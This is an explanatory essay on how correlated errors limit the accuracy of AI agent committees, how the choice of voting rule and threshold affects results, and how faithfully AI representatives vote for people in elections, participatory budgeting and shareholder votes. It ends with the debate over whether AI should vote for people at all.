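Most agents are neither copies nor fully independent. Their error correlation, r, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the average correlation between pairs of voters is r, the effective number of independent voters is

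N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance in the share of correct votes. When voters are independent, this variance is proportional to 1/N, so chance matters less as the committee grows. A correlation of r between votes multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, because each vote is correlated with the N − 1 others. The effective number is the size of the independent committee that would have the same variance.

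If r is 0.4, three voters are worth 1.7 independent ones, nine are worth 2.1 and a hundred are worth just under 2.5. No number of voters can be worth more than 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

The effective number doesn't by itself give the majority's accuracy, because three agents with the same pairwise correlations could still differ in how often all three fail together. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, assumed that some questions are easier than others, and that on any one question three agents are equally likely to be right and err independently. If the difficulty of the questions follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, the majority is right with probability

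p × (p + r(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r)

If three agents are each right 60% of the time, this formula gives their majority a 64.8% chance of being right when the correlation r is 0, 62.6% when r is 0.2, 60.8% when r is 0.5 and 60% when r is 1. A correlation of 0.2 therefore removes nearly half of the 4.8-point gain that voting gives independent agents.

Correlation also limits what a very large committee can achieve. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, modelled each agent's judgment as a mixture of a component that all the agents share and one of its own. In a huge committee the individual components average out, but the shared component remains, and when it is badly wrong most agents err together. If ρ is the correlation between these underlying judgments, which is usually higher than the correlation between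 the errors themselves, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are each right 80% of the time, with ρ at 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for one agent. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that under similar assumptions even the best possible way of combining the answers has the same limit.

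### How independent are AI agents in practice?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

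Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates who voted independently, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder than others. The table compares their accuracy with that of the real panel on four tasks:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
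| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In the main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An operator who treats a unanimous answer as almost certainly correct would be making a serious mistake.

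Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the question made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of the human labellers. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine models were worth only 1.99 independent votes on RewardBench, where the answers are more definite. The models Kohli tested are now well behind the frontier, but newer models' mistakes won't necessarily be more independent. Zhang cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors.

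Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The models' most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they voted for the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The vote still did much better than the average model, which scored 74.6%, and it beat 11 of the 15. It probably lost to the best model partly because the weakest models, which scored below 60%, had the same voting weight as the strongest. A majority can do worse than its best member even when the members err independently. For example, if one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time.

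At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. It therefore seems too generous to conclude from the 98.4% figure, as Manrique and colleagues do, that the group "knows" the answers but voting fails to recover them.

The highest correlation comes from Zhang's records of daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to buy or sell large US stocks from February to November 2026. On 177 occasions, all three made a call on the same stock and the result was known about a month later. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average model and an estimated 64.9% for a majority of three independent models.

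In more than 95% of these calls, all three models advised buying, so they were all right when the stock rose and all wrong when it fell. Agents that nearly always give the same answer will have highly correlated errors, even if they reach it in different ways. The sample also leaves out days on which any model advised holding, which may make the models look more alike than they were.

### How many votes should it take?

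Majority rule treats the two possible mistakes alike, but approving unsafe code may be much worse than rejecting safe code. Suppose three agents review programs independently, and each approves 80% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones:

| Approvals required | Good programs rejected | Bad programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 57.8% |
| Two | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| Three | 48.8% | 1.6% |

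If half the programs are bad, and approving a bad one is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the committee should require two approvals. If approving a bad one is ten times as harmful, it should require all three. But if the agents are copies of one another, requiring all three approvals provides no extra protection, because every threshold rejects 20% of the good programs and approves 25% of the bad ones.

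Li and Hai tested this choice with 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai used half of the cases to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, and chose thresholds based on those estimates. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

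They scored each committee by the loss from its mistakes, weighting one kind of mistake from a quarter to four times as heavily as the other. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the weights and the individual error rates, while assuming that errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking correlation into account reduced it further, to 50.77. So about four fifths of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold without any statistics on correlation. To make that adjustment, an operator has to decide which mistake is worse and by how much.

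In the same data, asking one model several times gained little when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict. The median correlation between the underlying judgments of repeated runs was 1.00, and a majority of three runs did barely better than a single run. The average correlation between models from different families was about 0.6.

### What happens when agents can see one another's answers?

Voters with independent evidence can stop voting independently if they see each other's answers. Suppose 101 voters each have private evidence that is right 60% of the time. They announce their answers in turn and break ties in favour of their own evidence. If the first two say A, the third should say A even if their own evidence favours B, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The remaining 98 voters are in the same position, so their votes add no information either.

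If the first two voters disagree, their votes cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The final majority is therefore right with probability 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If all 101 had voted in secret, the probability would have been 98%. Every voter in this example behaves sensibly, so conformity can arise without timidity or a wish to please.

AI agents may also follow votes that contain no information at all. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, had an agent answer multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU after seeing other agents' ballots. In one version of the test, they replaced the real ballots with random ones:

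| Model | One agent alone | After seeing real ballots | After seeing random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 69.7% | 69.7% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 64.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 82.1% | 70.9% |

Seeing the real ballots helped GPT-4 somewhat, and it was fairly resistant to the random ones. Qwen-2-72B gained nothing from the real ballots and lost 30 points when shown the random ones. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. Zhang cites other experiments in which language models changed their public decisions after seeing ambiguous signals from other agents.

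Discussion can have a similar effect. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, ran debates between agents that used the same Llama 3 model but had different expert roles. The first agent proposed an answer, and the others often made only small changes to it. When every agent had to draft its own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, rose by an average of 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents drafted separately and then saw only one another's latest solutions.

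Adding agents to the debate also tended to raise accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. This suggests that, at least on tasks like these, an operator with a fixed budget is better off collecting more separate answers than extending the discussion.

### What does the voting rule add?

Designers of early multi-agent systems paid little attention to voting rules. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in 2024 and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality. One system added up numerical utilities, and none of the systems that held votes used ranked ballots.

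The researchers then asked agents to rank the options in each exam question and counted the ballots under six rules, including plurality, Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs. On MMLU, the best and worst rules were less than one point apart for each of the eight models. For some models, using a vote instead of a single agent mattered more than the choice of rule. GPT-4 scored 75.6% with one agent and between 81.9% and 82.5% under the six rules, but Qwen-1.5-110B gained at most 0.1 points. Three agents were usually enough to get the benefit.

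Ranked ballots can still help when voters would otherwise give only one answer each. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) modifies self-consistency, a method that runs the same model several times and takes its most common answer. In the modified version, the model ranks the possible answers on each run. The paper illustrates this with four runs that each rank four options. A comes first twice and last twice, B comes first once and second three times, and C comes first once. A wins under plurality, but B wins under Borda by nine points to six.

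They ran each model eight times per question on six sets of questions and compared three ways of counting the rankings with ordinary self-consistency. The best of the three raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 71.4% to 76.7%, mostly because of gains on questions about dates and scrambled words. For the stronger GPT-4-turbo, accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 87.4%. With either model, the three methods were within half a percentage point of each other, so the extra information on the ballots mattered more than the choice of ranked rule.

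Self-consistency raised GPT-3.5's score by about three points even with single answers, although Li and Hai found almost no benefit from repeated runs. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' questions required several steps of reasoning, and a model can make a mistake at a different step in each run. A model that judges a claim in one step has fewer chances to vary.

### Voting or consensus?

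Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting with consensus, in which agents keep revising a shared answer until enough of them agree. They used three agents and kept the model and roles the same. The table leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision:

| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
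| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, voting did 13.2 points better than consensus on the reasoning tasks and 2.8 points worse on the knowledge tasks. The researchers suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus gives them more chances to catch a factual error.

This pattern is less regular than the averages suggest. Two thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, while voting and consensus nearly tied on StrategyQA. Agents also had to talk for at least three rounds before voting, but took an average of only 1.4 rounds to reach consensus. The experiment is better evidence that the procedure can matter a great deal on a particular task than that voting suits reasoning in general.

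Approval voting failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases. The agents often marked every answer as acceptable, which produced many ties. Voters who want different things have a reason to leave some options unmarked, but these agreeable agents apparently had no such reason. An operator using approval ballots should check how often the agents mark everything, and could limit the number of marks or ask for a ranking instead.

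### Giving better agents more weight

If some agents are more accurate than others, the committee can give them more votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weights for agents that err independently. For a choice between two answers, an agent with accuracy x should have a weight of ln(x / (1 − x)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker agents to outvote the stronger one.

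Operators often don't know how accurate their agents are, but they can sometimes estimate it from how often the agents agree, even without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose three agents answer many yes-or-no questions. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. If their errors are independent and each is right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively.

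Ai and colleagues built several methods on this idea. One adapts the "surprisingly popular" method for human crowds, which asks people to predict how others will answer and picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. The researchers calculate from past answers how well one agent's answer predicts another's, rather than asking the agents for predictions. Under their assumptions, the original method was worse than majority voting, so they reversed part of the calculation.

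With four strong models, the best methods tested beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.7% at predicting which of two answers people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% at predicting which mothers would drop out of a phone-based health programme. Gains were larger for some groups that included weaker models.

Agents can agree because they share a mistake, and the method may then give them extra weight. Kohli tested related ways of weighting the nine judges. The reliable ones, including one that used the correct answers to set its weights, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

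### Choosing members and checking their reasoning

A group can also choose its committee of models more carefully. Turkmen and colleagues turned medical exam questions into yes-or-no questions and compared ways of choosing a few models from a pool of 12. Picking the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, gave an error rate of 17.0%. Adding models one at a time, based on how much new information each provided about the right answer, gave an error rate of 16.3%.

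In one run, this second method chose fairly accurate models from four developers. A method that put more weight on avoiding overlap added much weaker models early, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Diversity helps only if the different answers are often right. The best single model in the pool had an error rate of about 17%, and the carefully chosen committee, with four more members, improved on that by less than a percentage point.

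A committee can also compare the reasons behind its votes instead of counting them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines several agents' reasoning into a tree that branches wherever they disagree. Another model then compares the steps just after each split and chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers trained this model on examples designed to stop it from simply siding with the larger group.

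Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, the method was about three points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another. Majority voting is always wrong in such cases. Having a model judge the complete answers did about as well as majority voting overall, so comparing the specific steps where agents disagreed seems to matter. The experiments used small models, and a wrong step is easier to identify in a calculation than in a legal or medical judgment.

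### How much depends on the rule?

When each agent on a committee gets one vote, the choice among standard voting rules appears to matter much less than how independent the agents' errors are. Switching between six ranked rules changed accuracy on MMLU by less than a point, while Kohli's panel would have gained between 7 and 22 points on the four tasks if its members had erred independently. Nobody knows how to make existing models that independent, so an operator can't expect to recover all the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

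Correlation also helps explain why the voting rule matters so little. When agents share their errors, most of them usually give the same answer, and most standard rules elect an option that most voters rank first. Switching between these rules can correct a mistake only when no option has a majority of first places. The approval threshold is an exception, because a committee can require more than a majority to approve something. This can be worthwhile when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong rejection.

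The quality of the members matters too. Kohli's best model matched or beat the panel on all four tasks, and the best model on Colombian law beat the vote of all 15 by six points. The researchers identified these models by checking the correct answers, which an operator can do only with questions whose answers are already known. An operator who has such questions should test every agent alone before paying for a committee. Without them, a vote still reduces the risk of relying on a bad agent. Choosing one of the 15 legal models at random would have given an expected score of 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote.

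## When AI agents vote for people, which rules preserve the people's choice?

An AI representative votes based on what a particular person wants, so judging its vote requires some idea of how that person would have voted. An AI committee answering a question of fact, by contrast, succeeds if it finds the right answer.

### What makes a representative faithful?

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider a representative good if the group reaches an outcome that its members value as much, on average, as the one they would have reached if the represented person had taken part.

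Jarrett and colleagues think that requiring an agent to do exactly what the person would do is too strict, because the agent can word an argument differently without changing the decision. Even close imitation may not preserve the decision, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

Researchers tested whether language models could stand in for people in written discussions, where three to five people in the UK tried to agree on a political question. A language model drafted a joint statement, each participant criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers then trained other models to write the critiques in place of one participant or all of them. With the best of these models, the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as those based on the participants' own critiques. However, these values came from a model that predicts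 agreement, not from the participants.

In a large vote, the outcome is a poor test of how well an agent represents a voter. One ballot almost never decides a national election, so an agent that voted at random would nearly always pass. The test is more informative when agents replace many voters at once, but even then it makes sense to check individual ballots too.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

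Suppose 55% of a large electorate prefers A to B, and each representative has a 15% chance of voting the wrong way. A loses 15% of its supporters' votes but gains 15% of B's, so it finishes with 53.5% and still wins. If the representatives are still right 85% of the time but every error turns an A vote into a B vote, A finishes with 40% and loses.

The voting rule also affects whether errors change the outcome. If 70% of voters support a change, random errors at the same rate reduce its measured support to 64%. The change still passes under majority rule but fails if it needs two thirds.

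Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for one-sided errors in AI votes. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of nearly 11,000 Americans who had reported how they voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each profile listed the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, Claude predicted 85% of the votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. Its errors within some groups were much larger, and they went the same way in every election:

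| Error in Claude's Democratic share (points) | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Claude exaggerated real differences between groups. When a profile gave only a person's gender, Claude assigned every man to one party and every woman to the other. In a national count, the errors for men and women partly cancel, but errors linked to education might not cancel in a vote counted by district, because some districts have far fewer graduates than others.

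Asking Claude again didn't help, since it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the error. For Native Americans in 2020, the error rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them.

Leaving out information worked better, but only for some traits. Removing education from the profiles reduced Claude's largest error for any education group from 10.9 points to 3.9. Removing race made its Democratic share for Black voters, which had been nearly correct, 18.5 points too low. Individual accuracy barely changed, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed both effects.

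A representative that knows little about its owner must rely on a default, which also pushes errors in one direction. In the weekend-planning example from Chen and colleagues, the plan moved from 55, midway between the two people's ideals, to 57.5 when only Alice revealed something to her representative. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, their combined loss rises from 1,250 to 1,262.5. Representatives can't bring it below 1,250, because the midpoint minimizes it, but they can still leave the pair better off overall if they save enough time.

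### Equal shares

The best-known claim that some rules protect people from their representatives' errors comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. The usual method funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any that don't fit in the remaining budget.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six of them support two projects, a playground and a bike path, which cost 50 each. The other four support a library corner that costs 40. If the most popular projects are funded first, the playground and the bike path use up the whole budget, and the four library supporters get nothing.

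Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the money, here 10, to be spent only on projects that voter supports. It considers projects starting with those that have the most votes, and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together:

1. The playground's six supporters have 60 between them. Each pays 8.33, and the playground wins.
2. The same six voters support the bike path, but they have only 10 left, so it loses.
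3. The library corner's four supporters have 40, exactly what it costs, so it wins.

The remaining 10 can't buy anything here. Cities that use equal shares usually add a further step to spend most of what is left.

An AI representative's mistake can affect the two methods differently:

| Ballots | Funding by popularity | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Playground, bike path | Playground, library corner |
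| One playground supporter recorded as a library supporter | Three-way tie for two places | Playground, library corner |
| One library supporter recorded as a playground supporter | Playground, bike path | Playground only |

In both errors, a playground supporter also supports the bike path. The equal shares result survives the first error but not the second, because the library corner needed every one of its supporters to win. If it cost 30 instead of 40, it would win in all three cases. So equal shares isn't always the more stable method, but under it a cheap project with more supporters than it needs is unlikely to lose because of errors like these.

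### The Aarau study

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared the methods using real voters. Its main case was a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, one of the first places to use equal shares. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible residents divided 50,000 francs among 33 projects. Each voter had ten points to spread over at least three projects.

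The researchers created more than 50,000 AI voters, each based on a real person's survey answers. For Aarau, a prompt could include the person's age, education and politics, the kinds of project they cared about, and what they wanted from the result, such as good-value projects. Six language models filled in the ballots: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the votes directly from the survey answers.

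They compared these ballots with the people's own:

| Vote | Options | People represented | Average agreement with their ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections, 2012–2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey with hypothetical projects | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Aarau's real vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% |

The study covers 363 simulated elections, but they all draw on the same three sets of voters, with different combinations of model, ballot, counting rule and prompt. All 342 budgeting elections come from one Swiss city.

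The percentages measure how often the AI and the person agree on which of two options ranks higher. If a person gives three projects 4, 2 and 1 points, the ballot ranks the first project above the second and third, and the second above the third. If the AI puts the same project first but swaps the other two, it matches two of these three comparisons. With only two options, the measure is the share of votes that the AI got right.

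With 33 projects, even partly correct ballots score low. Suppose a person and an AI each approve three projects and agree on one of them. The person's ballot contains 90 comparisons, since each approved project beats the 30 others. The AI matches 28 of these, or 31%. An AI choosing three projects at random would match about 8.5% on average. This chance rate depends on the type of ballot and how many projects each voter supports, but 5.7% looks no better than guessing. The survey result isn't clearly better than chance, because random ballots that approve two of five projects would match 30%.

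The models did use some of the information about people in their prompts. Leaving out people's preferences for kinds of project reduced agreement by 18.1%, the largest drop for any type of information. Still, these models were not reliable enough to fill in one person's budgeting ballot.

The group results matched far better. The researchers compared which projects won and lost when people voted and when AI voted for them. Agreement averaged 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, 31.6% higher than under funding by popularity. Phragmén's rule is another proportional method, which spreads the cost of the winning projects as evenly as it can among their supporters.

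### Does the rule deserve the credit?

Part of that advantage comes from the measure, because equal shares funds more projects, and two long lists of winners agree more by chance than two short ones. If a rule twice picked five projects at random from the full list of 33, the two results would agree on about 13% of comparisons between a winner and a loser. With 16 winners each time, they would agree on about 26%.

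Majumdar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of winners under both rules, keeping only the most popular equal-shares winners. Agreement under equal shares was still 22.8% higher, so the number of winners explains some of the advantage, but not most of it.

Project costs probably explain much of the rest. The researchers point out that cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win no matter who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of Aarau's voters, equal shares still funded 84% of the original winners. Holding the number of winners equal doesn't remove this effect, because equal shares still favours cheaper projects.

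This would also explain how ballots that look little better than guesses could produce a fairly accurate result. Counting random ballots under the same rules would be a good test. If they also produced 60% or 70% agreement under equal shares, the agreement would come mostly from the rule and the project prices, with very little from the AI voters. A rule that keeps funding the same cheap projects protects a city from bad ballots, but it may also respond less when residents change their minds.

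Another limitation is that all six models were already well behind the best available when the journal version, *Generative AI voting*, appeared in February 2026. No one seems to have published a replication of the budgeting results with current models. The closest study, by Qi and colleagues, covers only two-party elections. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about as often as the older models had been, and no more often than the small Llama model. This suggests the main limit is how little a short profile reveals about a person, which a better model can't fix by itself.

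Using a person's own earlier choices may help more. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. After training on some of these choices, language models predicted the others better than assuming that each person always prefers their own side's proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a small sample of voters also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone. These models were old too, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the study didn't test the predictions under different voting rules.

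### Representing people who are likely to stay away

The strongest practical case for AI representatives is that many people don't vote. In Aarau, about 88% of eligible residents didn't take part. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify three overlapping groups of voters who seemed likely to abstain: those with weak digital skills, those with little interest in politics and those who distrusted institutions. They removed members of each group, recounted the votes, then let AI vote on behalf of some of the people they had removed.

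They measured how much of the lost agreement with the full result the representatives restored. For example, if absences reduced agreement to 80% and representatives raised it to 90%, half the loss was recovered. Representatives of people with little interest in politics recovered up to 50% more than representatives of randomly chosen people. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those who distrusted institutions. Representatives of likely abstainers mostly restored projects that had wrongly lost, while representatives of random voters more often removed projects that had wrongly won.

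The choice of rule mattered less here. The proportional rules recovered 7.5% more than funding by popularity, or 6.7% more when the number of winners was the same.

The "abstainers" in this test had all voted, and the researchers based the prompts on surveys these voters had filled in before and after the vote. Real abstainers often leave no such information, and they may want different things from voters who resemble them. An AI would have to represent them while knowing little about them, which is when its default assumptions matter most.

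### Ballot formats and the order of options

A representative may also vote differently depending on how the ballot is designed. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeat a voting experiment first run with people. Both the voting method and the order of the options changed the models' choices. Giving each model a persona reduced some of these biases, but asking it to reason step by step didn't make its votes more like people's. The collective results were also likely to be less diverse than when people voted.

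Majumdar and colleagues found similar effects in Aarau. When the same AI voter filled in different kinds of ballot, its choices agreed between 71% and 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 97% for people. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers derived people's single-choice and approval ballots from the points they gave in the real vote, so those ballots were bound to be consistent. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model, but apparently because it kept choosing from a small set of projects.

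If every representative sees the options in the same order, bias from that order can change the winner. Suppose 52 of 100 people prefer B to A, but a tenth of the representatives on each side pick whichever option comes first. If A is always first, B gets only 46.8 votes on average and loses. If the operator shuffles the order separately for each representative, those votes split evenly on average, and B gets 51.8. Shuffling takes little effort, so there is little reason not to do it. It can't correct a bias towards a particular kind of option, such as environmental projects, because that bias doesn't depend on the option's position in the list.

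### Delegates in repeated votes

A group that votes often can try to be fair over time by giving more weight to people who keep losing. In one such rule, Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1. The option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Everyone then gains 1, and the winning option's supporters share a deduction equal to the number of voters.

Suppose a group of 20 has a fixed majority of 14 and a minority of six. In the first round, the majority wins and its members split a deduction of 20 from their weight, which leaves them with 0.57 each, or 8 in total. The six losers now have 2 each, or 12 in total, so they win the second round.

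Absences disrupt this system. Someone who misses ten rounds gains 1 each time and never loses any, so they return with a weight of 11. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving each absent voter a delegate that learns from their past votes. The delegate is a simple statistical model, not a language model. It estimates how much the voter cares about each feature of an option, such as cost or feasibility, and approves the options that score high enough.

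In simulated votes among groups of 20, the delegates kept the results about as fair as full attendance would have, until people missed more than half the rounds. When people hardly ever voted, the delegates had too little to learn from. The test was easy in one respect, because the simulated voters, like the delegates, decided by weighing an option's features, so the delegates only had to estimate the weights. Real voters may care about things that no list of features includes.

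The simulations also show that accurate delegates preserve the voting rule's faults. Under ordinary approval voting, the minority sometimes did better when people were absent, because it could win whenever enough of the majority was away. Accurate delegates would cast the absent majority members' votes, so the minority would lose that advantage.

### Voting for shareholders

Millions of people own shares through funds, and the fund's manager usually votes those shares at company meetings without knowing what each investor wants. Some managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a trial by Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as representatives that predict each investor's vote from surveys or interviews.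 Investors would see how their representative voted and why, and could correct it.

The fund would still have to combine the predictions, and the method it uses can change the result. Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and the AI estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 60%, 20% and 40%. Weighting these estimates by ownership gives 46% support. If the fund instead rounds each estimate to a yes or a no before weighting it, the largest investor counts as a yes, the other two count as no, and support is 55%. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would vote no under the first method and yes under the second. If it split its votes in proportion to support, the two methods would differ by only nine points, and the smaller investors would keep some influence under both.

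Using probabilities doesn't always make much difference. In the study by Qi and colleagues, averaging a model's repeated answers changed a group's vote share by at most 1.5 points, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. Probabilities would matter more if a model could reliably indicate when it was unsure.

Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a representative could eventually vote as its owner would with more time and knowledge. This is a different goal from the one Jarrett and colleagues set. A busy investor who would vote yes today might vote no after a week of study, and an agent couldn't then match both votes. The informed vote would also be much harder to check, because an investor who hasn't done the study can't reliably say how they would have voted after it.

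### The case against delegating a vote

Having an AI agent vote for people might not be a good idea even if it represented them perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate group decisions and don't recommend them as a substitute for human accountability.

One objection is that people should carry out democracy themselves, whatever the outcome. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a book of essays, one of which argues that democracy must remain a human practice of judgment, disagreement and responsibility. The Spanish journalist David Bollero (2026) takes a similar view of voting in *Que la IA no vote por ti* ("Don't let AI vote for you"), calling it one of the tasks that belong to us and should not be transferable.

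This disagreement is partly about values, but it is also practical. People often work out what they think because they have to decide. Someone who always leaves the decision to an agent may never form an opinion about a new tax or a new bridge, and then there is no choice for the agent to preserve. The agent's prediction could also become self-fulfilling if the person reads its explanation and comes to agree with it. Fulay and colleagues worry that people could gradually lose the ability to judge such questions and any real influence over them.

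If a representative misjudges its owner's wishes and the vote is close, it also isn't clear whether the owner, the operator or the developer should be responsible for the result. A secret ballot makes this worse, since the person can't easily prove how they would have voted. Majumdar and colleagues also ask who should choose the information that representatives learn from. If one company's model votes for millions of people, a small shared bias could reverse a close election. Claude's overall error of 3.1 points for 2020 would be enough to do so.

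Staying at home can also be a deliberate choice. Suppose a club has 100 members and a vote counts only if at least 50 take part. Forty members support a proposal, 30 oppose it, and the rest don't care and won't vote. If the opponents stay at home, only 40 people vote and the proposal fails. If AI representatives cast ballots on the opponents' behalf, turnout reaches 70 and the proposal passes 40–30, so the opponents lose even though their ballots match their views. Majumdar and colleagues' proposal excludes people who abstain on purpose, but an operator may find it hard to tell them from people who were ill or forgot.

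But low turnout is also a problem. A vote in which 12% of residents take part may already misrepresent the city, and those who don't vote often have less time, confidence or skill. Majumdar and colleagues favour a limited use of AI to help these people start voting for themselves, after which they would no longer need it. An agent could also draft a ballot for its owner to approve. The person would still make the decision, but this would do less for people who never look at the draft.

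The objections seem weakest for shareholders, because someone else already votes for them and usually knows less about them than an AI representative would. They are much stronger in a public election, where people can vote for themselves and the losers need to believe that their fellow citizens decided the result, rather than a model's predictions about those citizens.

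## What happens when AI agents write the options as well as rank them?

AI agents can write the options on a ballot as well as vote on options that others have written. A group that wants a joint statement on abortion or AI policy has no fixed list of statements to choose from, and a language model can draft dozens in minutes. Two systems built to produce such statements, the Habermas Machine and Habermolt, pick the winning draft with the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that Markus Schulze developed in 1997.

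### How the Schulze method works

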